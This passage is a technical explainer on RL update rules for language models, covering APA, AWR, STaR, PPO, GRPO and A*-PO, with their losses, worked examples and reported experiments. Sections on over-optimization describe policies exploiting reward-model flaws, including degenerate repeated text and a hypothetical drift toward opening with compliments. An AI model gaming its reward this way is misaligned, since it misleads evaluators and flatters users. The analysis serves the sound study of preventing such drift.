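With a small λ, even small advantages can change the policy a lot. The target probabilities depend on the ratio Adv/λ, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect on them as halving λ, and a λ that suits one reward scale may be badly wrong for another. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no advantage can exceed 1. The target is then at most 2.7 times the original probability at λ = 1, but can be about 22,000 times the original at λ = 0.1.

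The target is always a multiple of the probability under π_init, so this limit holds for the whole run unless the reference policy changes during training.

### Fitting the policy to the target

An older method fits a target of this form by weighted imitation. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, introduced it (AWR for short) for simulated robots and simple games. In the version that Zhu and colleagues adapted to language models, the loss is

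$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{AWR}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

AWR is supervised finetuning with a weight on each token. STaR's filter amounts to weights of 1 and 0, but AWR's weights are never 0. At λ = 0.1, a token with an advantage of +0.05 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with an advantage of −0.05 gets 0.61, so the model imitates both, but the first more strongly.

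This is a problem for language because a long piece of text rarely occurs twice, so a batch usually contains only one sampled token for a given state. AWR's loss raises that token's probability even if its advantage is negative. A bad token becomes less likely only indirectly, when training on better tokens in similar states takes probability away from it. With enough samples, the updates are correct on average, but each one is noisy.

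The weights can also become enormous, because the advantage is in the exponent. An advantage of 1 at λ = 0.1 gives a weight of about 22,000. Peng and colleagues capped the weights for this reason. Zhu and colleagues found that AWR's loss exploded at λ = 0.1 and had to use λ = 1.

APA instead minimizes the squared difference between the policy's log probability and the logarithm of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{APA}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \left(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid s) - \frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

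Now an advantage of 1 at λ = 0.1 adds 10 to the expression in brackets, which is large but manageable. A token with a negative advantage gets a target below its original probability, so training directly lowers the token's probability.

APA's loss also contains π_init, whereas AWR's does not. AWR's data come from π_old, so each round multiplies the latest policy's probabilities by new factors. This limits the change within a round, but nothing keeps the policy close to π_init over many rounds.

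The gradient of APA's loss shows how it relates to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{APA}} = \frac{2}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

At the first step, π_θ and π_init are the same network, so the first term in the brackets is zero and each token contributes −(2/λ) Adv ∇log π_θ to the gradient. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the step raises or lowers each token's log probability in proportion to its advantage. This is exactly a policy gradient step with the learning rate multiplied by 2/λ (20 at λ = 0.1).

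After that, the first term starts to matter. The log probability of the token with a probability of 0.20 and a target of 0.33 has to rise by 0.5. When the token's probability reaches 0.26, half of that distance remains, so the loss pulls half as strongly. At 0.33 the pull is zero. If training on other tokens raises the probability to 0.40, the loss pulls it back down. PPO's clipping also stops an update that has gone far enough, but only within one batch.

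### The procedure

To run APA you need a model that has already been through supervised finetuning, a set of prompts, a way to score responses, and a value network. Keep a frozen copy of the model as π_init. Then repeat these steps:

1. Sample a batch of rollouts from the current policy and score each one. For the rest of the round, this version of the policy is π_old.
2. Run the value network on every partial response in the batch and compute an advantage for each token.
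3. Run π_init on the same text, record the log probability that it gives each token, and add Adv/λ. The sum is the target for the policy's log probability.
4. Take several gradient steps on the policy and the value network.
5. Discard the rollouts and start again with the updated policy.

Step 2 uses *generalized advantage estimation*, which is also the usual choice with PPO. It first compares the value network's predictions before and after each token:

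$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is zero for every token but the last, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less (or equally, if γ = 1). The estimated advantage adds up these differences over the rest of the rollout, with smaller weights for later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \kappa\gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + (\kappa\gamma)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

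Zhu and colleagues write λ for both κ and the KL weight, but the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.

κ controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value network. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, the value was 0.74 before the model wrote the product of 7 and 6, and 0.1 after it wrote "48". Suppose the model later corrects this mistake and earns the reward of 1. With κ = 0, the advantage of "48" is 0.1 − 0.74 = −0.64, which correctly penalizes the mistake. With κ = 1 and no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is 1 − 0.74 = +0.26, so the mistake is reinforced because the model happened to recover. But with κ = 0, an untrained value network that predicts 0.74 everywhere would give "48" an advantage of zero, whatever happened afterwards. Values of κ between 0 and 1 mix the two kinds of error.

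In step 4, the value network learns to predict its own old estimate plus the advantage:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \sum_{s,a} \big(V(s) - V^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(s) - \hat{A}(s,a)\big)^2$$

With κ = 1, that is 0.74 + 0.26 = 1, the reward the rollout earned. The total loss is APA's loss plus η times this one, where η is a fixed weight. Zhu and colleagues used a completely separate value network. The PPO code they started from, in the open-source library trlX, instead adds a small extra output to the policy, which saves memory but makes the two tasks share one network.

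APA uses the same four networks as standard RLHF if it has a reward model, or three if an answer check replaces the reward model. Its update is simpler than PPO's because it needs no probability ratio, no clipping and no KL penalty in the reward. Zhu and colleagues count one major setting to tune, λ, compared with PPO's two clipping ranges and the coefficients that control its KL penalty. This slightly understates the tuning because APA also has γ, κ, η and the learning rates, but so does PPO.

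They also tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 on a model with 125 million parameters. As expected, λ determined how far the policy moved from π_init and its final reward. Most of their other experiments used λ = 0.1.

### Setting the normalizer to 1

Whether Z is close to 1 depends on how large the advantages are compared with λ. For example, a state might have only three possible next tokens, with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and advantages of +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1.

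| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| APA's target, λ = 1 | 0.553 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 1.005 |
| APA's target, λ = 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.54 |
| Exact target π*, λ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Lowest APA loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1 |

The sum of APA's targets is Z. At λ = 1, the approximation is very good. At λ = 0.1, the value that Zhu and colleagues mostly used, token A has a target of 1.36, but a probability can't exceed 1. The last row gives the probabilities that minimize APA's loss if training on rollouts from the original policy runs to convergence. They are still fairly close to the exact target, but not equal to it.

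In the first round Z can never be less than 1, because the advantages average to zero under π_init and the exponential function curves upward. As long as the advantages are small compared with λ, Z is about

$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{init}}}[\mathrm{Adv}^2]}{2\lambda^2}$$

Dividing λ by 10 therefore makes the error about a hundred times as large, here from 0.005 to roughly 0.5.

This matters for the paper's main theoretical result. Theorem 1 states that the policy with the lowest expected loss is exactly π*, for every token that π_old could have produced. The proof inserts π* into the loss and concludes that the loss is zero, so that π* must be a minimizer. But the logarithm of π* is log π_init + Adv/λ − log Z, and the proof leaves out the last term. With it, the loss at π* is

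$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(\log Z(s))^2\big]$$

In the three-token example at λ = 0.1, π* has a loss of about 0.19. The probabilities in the last row of the table have a lower loss, about 0.12, so π* is not the minimizer. The claim that π* minimizes the loss holds exactly only when Z is 1 in every state the policy visits.

The theorem's second half gives an upper bound on the expected loss after training on n samples, and it relies on the same zero. Even with Z = 1, the bound would be of little use for real language models because it grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. A model with seven billion parameters would need billions of samples before the bound became informative.

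Zhu and colleagues offer two defences of the approximation. One is that the advantages are small. They expand the exponential and keep the first two terms:

$$Z(s) \approx 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{init}}}\big[\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(s,a)\big]$$

If π_old is still close to π_init, the average on the right is close to zero. The expansion is valid if Adv/λ is small compared with 1. Zhu and colleagues instead require Adv/λ to be small compared with the size of log π_init, and argue that this usually holds because most of the 50,000 tokens have tiny probabilities. However, Z is an average weighted by these probabilities, so it depends mainly on the few likely tokens, whose log π_init is close to zero.

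The other defence is that the policy changes slowly. The learning rate was only 0.000008 and the squared loss fell very gradually, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the normalizer did not matter much in practice. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, reviewed the method in 2023. It was not convinced by the intermediate approximations, because 0.1 is not a large value of λ, but it accepted the algorithm's good performance as the final justification.

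There is a better argument for it. If the loss included log Z, the gradient would contain one extra term. For tokens sampled from the policy that is being trained, the average of that term is proportional to

$$\log Z(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log Z(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Leaving out log Z therefore adds noise to a training step on fresh rollouts but does not change its average direction. If every step used fresh rollouts and exact advantages, and the network could represent any policy, training could settle only where the policy equals its own normalized target.

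The cancellation fails when the samples come from a policy other than the one being trained. The two policies differ slightly after the first gradient step on each batch, and much more with stored data. Slow updates help because they keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch.

Omitting the normalizer Z affects AWR less than APA. According to appliedAI, Z also disappears without comment from the AWR derivation by Peng and colleagues, who have acknowledged the slip. But weighted imitation always produces probabilities that sum to 1, so the omission changes only how much each state counts in AWR. In APA's loss, log Z is inside the square, so omitting it changes the fit itself. Some later squared-error methods keep the normalizer in the loss.

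The approximation needs more care with correctness rewards than with the rewards APA was designed for, because most tokens in a chat response hardly affect its score, whereas a single digit can decide whether a solution is right. In the 17 × 6 example, "42" has a probability of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.16, so its target at λ = 0.1 would be 3.96, but a probability can't exceed 1. In general, a token with original probability p has a target below 1 only if its advantage is less than λ log(1/p), which here requires a λ of at least 0.72.

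### The 2023 experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared APA with PPO and AWR on models that were small even then. All the rewards came from reward models.

| Data | Starting model | APA compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions | LLaMA, 7B | Higher reward at a similar KL divergence |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Pythia, 125M and 1B | Higher reward and smaller KL divergence |
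| The same | Pythia, 6B | Higher reward, but larger KL divergence |
| Summarization | GPT-Neo 2.7B and a 6B model | Higher reward from the same number of samples, better KL control |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness data | Dolly, 7B | APA improved the model and PPO did not |

In the StackExchange data, each answer's score was based on the logarithm of its upvotes, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scored 4. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the settings of all three methods so that the policies ended up about equally far from π_init. This makes the StackExchange comparison one of the fairest in the paper, because a method can often get more reward by drifting further. APA quickly reached a higher reward than the other two, while AWR showed some instability with every setting they tried.

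The APA paper also used GPT-4 to compare pairs of models' answers to StackExchange questions, with a preferred human answer as a reference. GPT-4 favoured APA's answers over those of PPO and the model before reinforcement learning.

On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consist of people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, PPO's reward rose at first and then fell in the two smaller models. APA and AWR stayed stable. In the 6B model, which is the largest and the most like the models people use, APA's higher reward came with a larger KL divergence, as appliedAI pointed out, so PPO had slightly better KL control. The plots suggest that APA's divergence increases with model size.

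Zhu and colleagues raised APA's λ to 1 only for Dolly, because its training needed a stronger constraint. They left AWR out of the Dolly comparison because its reward dropped immediately. The summarization and Dolly experiments each used two random seeds, and the additional tests of λ, the KL penalty and stored data used one. With so few runs, small differences between the curves don't mean much.

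AWR's poor results should not count heavily against it either, because Zhu and colleagues used fresh samples in their main experiments, a setting where AWR was already known to struggle. Peng and colleagues had designed it to reuse old data. Their version kept the 50,000 most recent samples, added about 2,000 new ones per round, and scored higher than PPO on all six of their standard control tasks. When they trained it only on fresh samples, it became unstable and performed noticeably worse. AWR's basic idea is still used for language models. For example, *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) applies weighted supervised finetuning with scores from another language model.

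In an additional test on the 125M model, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with and without its KL penalty. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but its KL divergence was much larger. With the penalty, PPO's reward began to fall partway through the run. The penalty's weight adapted to how far the policy had drifted, and once the policy had moved a long way, the penalty outweighed the reward.

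PPO's clipped update could learn as quickly as APA's, but the PPO runs collapsed because of how this implementation controlled the KL divergence. APA builds the limit on KL divergence into its target, where a single fixed number sets its strength. This is a useful advantage, but a narrower one than a general gain in sample efficiency. The PPO runs also mostly used trlX's default settings, and a well-tuned KL penalty might have avoided the collapse.

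Another problem is that the experiments scored APA with the same reward model that supplied the rewards during training. The abstract reports that APA beats PPO by a large margin with "a separate reward model" as the evaluator, but this means separate from the policy. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's flaws would look like an improvement in these plots. Such exploitation occurred in an earlier experiment cited by appliedAI, in which a model without a KL penalty earned a high reward for "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily". The appliedAI reviewer also wanted results on standard downstream tasks, which the paper does not have. The GPT-4 comparison provides some independent evidence, though only for one dataset.

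APA failed most clearly on stored data. Zhu and colleagues used the reward model to score all the existing prompts and responses in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained the 125M and 1B models on them without generating anything new. AWR did better than ILQL, another method for learning from fixed data, but none of the three methods, including APA, improved much on supervised finetuning.

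Zhu and colleagues attribute APA's failure to a mismatch between the data and the policy. The loss only constrains tokens that appear in the data, and the trained policy soon writes text it has had no guidance on. The missing normalizer may have contributed, since its effect no longer cancels on text from another source. Either way, APA needs new rollouts in every round, though a stock of old solutions can be useful for supervised finetuning beforehand.

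### Starling-7B

APA's best-known use outside the original paper is Starling-7B, an open chat model from late 2023. Zhu, Frick and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the description published with the model, that they trained it with APA. They started from Openchat 3.5 and used a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses.

Starling scored higher than Openchat 3.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10 (8.09 against 7.81), and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed baseline (92.0% against 88.5%). It scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (63.9% against 64.3%). Training improved GPT-4's ratings of the responses without making the model more knowledgeable, as one would expect from a reward based on GPT-4's preferences. No version was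 trained with PPO for comparison, so the scores show that APA can work at this size but not that it works better than the alternatives.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues went back to PPO for the next version, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, released in March 2024, and report an MT-Bench score of 8.12. They also switched to a newer starting model and a reward model with 34 billion parameters, so the small gain doesn't show which update rule is better.

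## What STaR, APA and PPO each do with the same answers

Suppose a model answers one question four times and gets it right once, so a correctness check gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. STaR, APA and PPO can all train on these answers, but each changes the model differently. The arithmetic is simplest if each whole answer counts as a single action.

### One correct answer out of four

STaR gives the rollouts weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model imitates the correct answer and learns nothing from the others. (The original STaR makes only one greedy attempt per question, so this is strictly its many-sample version, rejection sampling.)

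APA and PPO need advantages. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. This example uses the group average as the baseline, as GRPO does, whereas they normally use a value network.

AWR at λ = 1 turns the advantages into weights of exp(0.75) = 2.12 for the correct answer and exp(−0.25) = 0.78 for each of the three wrong ones. It therefore still trains the model to imitate wrong answers, and their combined weight (2.34) is greater than the correct answer's. At the same λ, APA's targets raise the log probability of the correct answer by 0.75 and lower that of each wrong answer by 0.25, which multiplies their original probabilities by the same 2.12 and 0.78.

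PPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer with a gradient proportional to the answer's advantage. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes this gradient for the correct answer once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and for a wrong answer once its probability falls to 0.8 times its old value.

To see where these rules lead, suppose that only one right answer and one wrong answer are possible, and that the model's true success rate is 25%. Training to convergence on this one batch gives:

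| Rule | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Weight 1 | Weight 0 | 100% |
| AWR, λ = 1 | Weight 2.12 | Weight 0.78 | 48% |
| APA, λ = 1 | Log probability +0.75 | Log probability −0.25 | 45% |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | Advantage +0.75 | Advantage −0.25 | 40% |

STaR raises the probability of the right answer to 100% because its training data contain only that answer, though real runs stop well before that. PPO stops directly raising the right answer's probability at 30%, but that probability keeps rising because PPO continues to lower the wrong answer's probability from 75% to 60%.

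The gap between the rules widens over several rounds. AWR multiplies the current odds of success by e (about 2.72) each round, so the success rate goes from 48% to 71% and then 87%. PPO without a KL penalty also keeps raising the success rate. APA settles at 48%, because its target is always computed from π_init and the right answer's advantage is always exactly 1 higher than the wrong one's. At λ = 1, the model would keep failing this question about half the time, however long it trained. At λ = 0.1, the limit is above 99.9%.

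*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, offers a common form for such rules. Each one adds up the gradients ∇log π of the sampled text, multiplied by a coefficient. For rejection sampling the coefficient is 1 or 0, and for PPO (before any clipping) it is the advantage. GRPO's coefficient also contains its KL penalty:

$$\hat{A} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

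APA is not among the methods that the paper covers, but its gradient fits the same form. Apart from a constant factor, its coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Adv} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}}$$

These two restraints are almost identical while the policy is close to its starting point, with β in place of λ, but they differ further away. Once an answer is 20 times as likely as it was originally, APA subtracts 3λ from the advantage, and this amount keeps growing as the answer becomes more likely. GRPO subtracts 0.95β at that point and can never subtract more than β.

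### Answers are made of tokens

The published versions of APA and PPO work token by token, which changes what their settings mean. Suppose the 40th token of a correct 100-token answer determines whether the answer is correct. A perfect value network predicts 0.25 before that token and 1 after it.

With κ = 0 and no discounting, the deciding token gets an advantage of 0.75 and all the others get zero. APA's targets then raise the log probability of the whole answer by 0.75/λ, as in the simple example. With κ = 1, each of the first 40 tokens gets 0.75, so the total increase is 30/λ. If every token gets the group-average advantage, as in GRPO, the total increase is 75/λ. A value of λ that allows only small changes when applied to whole answers can therefore allow very large ones when applied to tokens, depending on how the advantages are spread.

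PPO's clipping also applies to each token rather than to the whole answer. With a limit of 1.2 on each token's ratio, a 100-token answer can become about 80 million times (1.2^100) as likely within one batch. STaR avoids this problem because giving every token a weight of 1 is the same as giving the whole answer a weight of 1.

### Four correct answers, or none

If all four answers are correct, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so PPO gets no training signal from correctness. APA's target for each answer is its original probability, so APA changes nothing in the first round. In later rounds, if an answer has become more likely, APA moves its probability back toward the original value. STaR gives all four answers a weight of 1 and keeps training on them.

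Each round of STaR restarts from the original model, so solutions to problems that the latest model solves easily are still informative, but training on them does not always help. When Chaudhry ran one round of rejection-sampling finetuning on easy problems, 13,834 of 19,200 rollouts passed the check. Training on the passing rollouts for a total of 47 million tokens lowered the model's score by 1.4 points.

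If all four answers are wrong, the advantages are again zero, and so are STaR's weights. The only signal comes from rationalization, which adds a fifth response with a weight of 1. AWR gives each answer a weight of exp(0) = 1, so it imitates four wrong answers as strongly as four correct ones. When the samples are fresh, this effect cancels out on average, so it mostly adds noise.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all attempts in a group of four 81% of the time, and all attempts in a group of 16 44% of the time. Larger groups therefore help most on hard problems.

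A value network's prediction does not depend on how the other attempts turned out. If it predicts 0.25 and all four answers are wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.25, so PPO and APA make all four less likely without having a correct answer in the batch to make more likely instead.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training on groups in which every answer is wrong can do harm. They used a plain policy gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, so four wrong answers each got a weight of −1. Removing the all-wrong groups improved the training reward more than any other single change they tried, whereas removing the all-correct groups made little difference. They concluded that GRPO works well mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups. But this doesn't easily explain why subtracting the group average, which also gives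 these groups a weight of zero, did not improve the reward in their experiment.

There is also direct evidence that clipping and the use of wrong answers are separate choices. Xiong and colleagues added PPO's ratio and clipping to a method that trains only on correct answers, and average accuracy rose by almost four points for one model and almost two for another. Using the ratio without clipping did worse than using neither.

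*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat rejection sampling with fresh rollouts on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and attributes this to GRPO varying its coefficients and penalizing bad answers. However, GRPO got its rewards from a learned model and rejection sampling used an answer check, so the experiment changed both the training method and the reward source.

### How the methods differ from standard RLHF

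| | Standard RLHF with PPO | STaR | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Model trained on human comparisons | Answer check | Originally a reward model, later also a check |
| Use of wrong or low-scoring answers | Makes them less likely | Discards them, then retries with a hint | Sets a target below their original probability |
| Extra networks in memory | Three: reference policy, reward model, value network | None | Two with a check, three with a reward model |
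| What limits drift from the starting model | KL penalty over the run, clipping within each batch | Short training and a restart every round | A target tied to the starting model |
| Main settings to tune | About four: two clipping ranges, the initial KL weight and the target KL divergence | Two: training steps in the first round and their growth per round | One: λ |

The last row leaves out learning rates, batch sizes and the settings for estimating advantages, which PPO and APA share.

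A value network needs several times as much memory as a frozen copy of a model the same size, because training it also requires gradients and the optimizer's running averages. At two bytes per parameter, the frozen copy alone takes up 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues saved memory by building the value network as a four-layer branch on top of the policy. They had to stop the branch's gradients from flowing into the policy, because otherwise the two tasks interfered and training became unstable. Even so, their expert iteration runs generated about ten times as many rollouts as PPO in roughly the same time, about a day. They attribute this largely to PPO's memory requirements, which slowed sampling and forced smaller batches.

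How strong a KL penalty a correctness reward needs is less settled than the table suggests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that recent work on reasoning uses a very small KL penalty or none, with better results, and Chaudhry's GRPO runs had none. But Havrilla and colleagues found that a KL weight of 0.05 was critical. Without it, their PPO models collapsed after a little over a hundred updates, even though the reward came from checked answers. They suspect the cause was the unusual text of their training problems, which mixes broken sentences with marked-up calculations. A KL penalty can thus help keep the text coherent even when the reward is reliable.

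### Why the update rule matters more with a learned reward

With a reliable check, a policy earns the highest reward by solving every problem. All the update rules push toward that result, apart from the effect of any restraint on them, and differ mainly in speed and stability. When the reward comes from a reward model instead, the highest-scoring policy is usually one that exploits the model's mistakes. This is *over-optimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. The quality of the final policy then depends on where training stops, which depends on the update rule.

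For example, suppose a reward model adds one point to any response that opens with a compliment, and that this point outweighs every other difference between responses. At first, 1% of responses open with a compliment. A method that imitates the best of four sampled responses will pick one that opens with a compliment whenever there is one. If the model learns to match the selected responses, the share that open with a compliment rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds.

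A KL penalty limits how common compliments become, because the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(1/β). The share of answers with a compliment stops at 2.7% when β = 1 but reaches 99.6% when β = 0.1, so the penalty protects against a mistake in the reward model only if it is strong compared with the size of the mistake. The same calculation applies to APA's λ.

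Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration usually did as well as PPO or better on math problems with checkable answers, while earlier RLHF studies had found PPO better at satisfying human preferences. They suggest that the results differ because PPO copes better with an unreliable reward, since clipping and the KL penalty limit its drift and expert iteration has no such built-in protection.

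The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because it compares results from different studies, with different models and tasks. They also trained both methods with a network that predicts correctness, which allows a closer test. Starting from 7-billion-parameter models without supervised finetuning, expert iteration scored 31% on GSM8K when trained with the correctness check and 28% with the network, while PPO scored 32% and 29%. Both lost three points, but PPO should have lost less if its restraints gave it much more protection. However, these runs may have been too short for serious over-optimization, and a network trained to predict correctness is probably harder to exploit than one trained on human preferences.

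*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO on mathematics with 150-million-parameter models, even with a similar number of training samples. Expert iteration also moved more slowly toward a single solution format, which the paper tentatively attributes to restarting from the base model every round.

Those same restarts may provide some of the protection that Havrilla and colleagues say is missing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied pipelines that repeat the RLHF process, using a gold-standard reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimization decreased over successive rounds as the learned reward models improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. Restarting from the base policy was the most robust option, although it left less room for optimization. In STaR, a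 restart helps only if training stops before the model fully matches the selected data. Restarting would change nothing in the compliment example, because the model matches the data completely there.

### When the answer key is a preference

STaR can also train the reward model. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning, and names the better response. If people have already compared the two, their choice can serve as the answer key, although it is an opinion. *S2J* (2025) gives the reward used in this kind of training, which follows the same rule as for arithmetic, with 1 if the model's verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

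In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran the STaR loop this way with Llama 3.1 8B. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, which contains about 61,000 pairs of responses labeled by an AI.

Training only on correct judgements did not improve the model's agreement with the labels on new pairs, which was 67.4%, compared with 67.75% before training. Mahan and colleagues then also used the wrong judgements, with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO takes pairs of texts, here a judgement with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and widens the gap between their log probabilities relative to a reference policy. Agreement rose to 73.9%, about the same as for conventional reward models.

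The number of possible answers probably explains much of this. Suppose a judge that is right 68% of the time either works out the answer or guesses at random between two options. It must then work out the answer in 36% of cases and guess in the other 64%, and half of those guesses are right. Nearly half of the judgements that pass the filter are therefore guesses, and STaR trains on their reasoning in the same way as on the rest.

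Rationalization, in which the model sees the label before writing its reasoning, helped on new pairs from the same dataset, where the resulting judge matched the DPO version. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, it did worse than the untrained judge, while the DPO version did better. Mahan and colleagues suspect that reasoning written after seeing the answer differs too much from what the model would write on its own. They saw a similar problem when finetuning only on GPT-4's judgements, which gave 62.6% on UltraFeedback, also below the untrained judge.

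Correctness rewards have since become the mainstream way to train generative reward models, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen-Character Team. The team also found that with only two possible labels, models can guess correctly without sound reasoning, which adds considerable noise to the reward. To address this, the team rewards critiques for resembling those written by people, and trains another model to estimate this reward where no human critique exists.

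The judge can then provide the reward for training a different model. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) does this for AI agents that handle personal information. Annotators compare two responses on a scale from −2 to +2 and mark whether each one leaks private details. Reinforcement learning trains a judge to reproduce the average vote and the leak labels, and the judge then scores the agent's responses in pairs. The human labels are an answer key for the judge, but the agent's reward comes from a learned model, so over-optimization is possible again when training the agent, however accurately the judge's verdicts were checked during its own training.

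## Squared-error training without a value network

APA scores every token, so it needs a baseline for every partial answer, and it uses a value network to estimate them. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the squared error but treat a whole answer as one action. Each question then needs only one baseline, and a few sampled answers are enough to estimate it.

### GRPO's group average

GRPO, the update rule used to train DeepSeek-R1, is the main alternative to the squared-error methods. It doesn't need a value network either, because its baseline is the average reward of a group of rollouts. GRPO divides the difference between each reward and this baseline by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes on hard questions a large weight. In a large group, a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 when the pass rate is 25% and +4.36 when it is 5%.

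GRPO needs several fresh rollouts every time it revisits a question. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of clipping that also affects GRPO. At the first gradient step on a batch, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If that step is too large, clipping can stop the policy from moving further but can't pull it back. A squared-error loss can pull it back, because the gradient reverses once the policy passes the target.

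### Estimating the normalizer

For whole answers, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - V^*(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

Here β corresponds to APA's λ, and V* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. APA instead subtracts the average reward V, which leaves a normalizer Z that APA sets to 1. If V is the reference policy's average reward, then V* = V + β log Z. V* is practical to estimate, unlike the token-level Z, because it requires only a sample of complete answers from the reference policy.

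For a question with a 25% pass rate and β = 1/2, V* = ½ log(0.25 × e² + 0.75) = 0.48, so the advantages are +0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. Dividing these by β and exponentiating multiplies the probability of success by 2.84 and that of failure by 0.385, so the target rates are 71% and 29%. APA's advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 would set targets of 112% and 45%, so their sum, Z, is 1.58 instead of 1.

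| Pass rate | V* at β = 1/2 | r − V*, correct / wrong | GRPO, correct / wrong | Target pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | +0.86 / −0.14 | +4.36 / −0.23 | 28% |
| 25% | 0.48 | +0.52 / −0.48 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.72 | +0.28 / −0.72 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.95 | +0.05 / −0.95 | +0.33 / −3.00 | 99% |

V* is higher than the current pass rate, unless that rate is 0% or 100%, because V* reflects what the policy could achieve.

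### A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, turned this into a two-stage method called A*-PO. Before training, the reference policy writes eight answers to every question, and the formula above turns their rewards into an estimate of V*. This stage involves no gradients, so it can run in parallel on fast text-generation software. During training, the current policy writes one answer per question, and gradient steps reduce

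$$\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat{V}^*(x)\big)\right)^2$$

Apart from a factor of β², this loss is APA's loss for whole answers, with V* in place of the value network. It doesn't require clipping or a group of fresh rollouts.

Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, on a 500-question test set called MATH500, were:

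| Method | MATH500 | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8% | | |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 hours | 93% |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 hours | 78% |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 hours | 99% |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 hours | 77% |

REBEL, another squared-error method, fits the difference in reward between two answers to the same question. The time for A*-PO includes its first stage.

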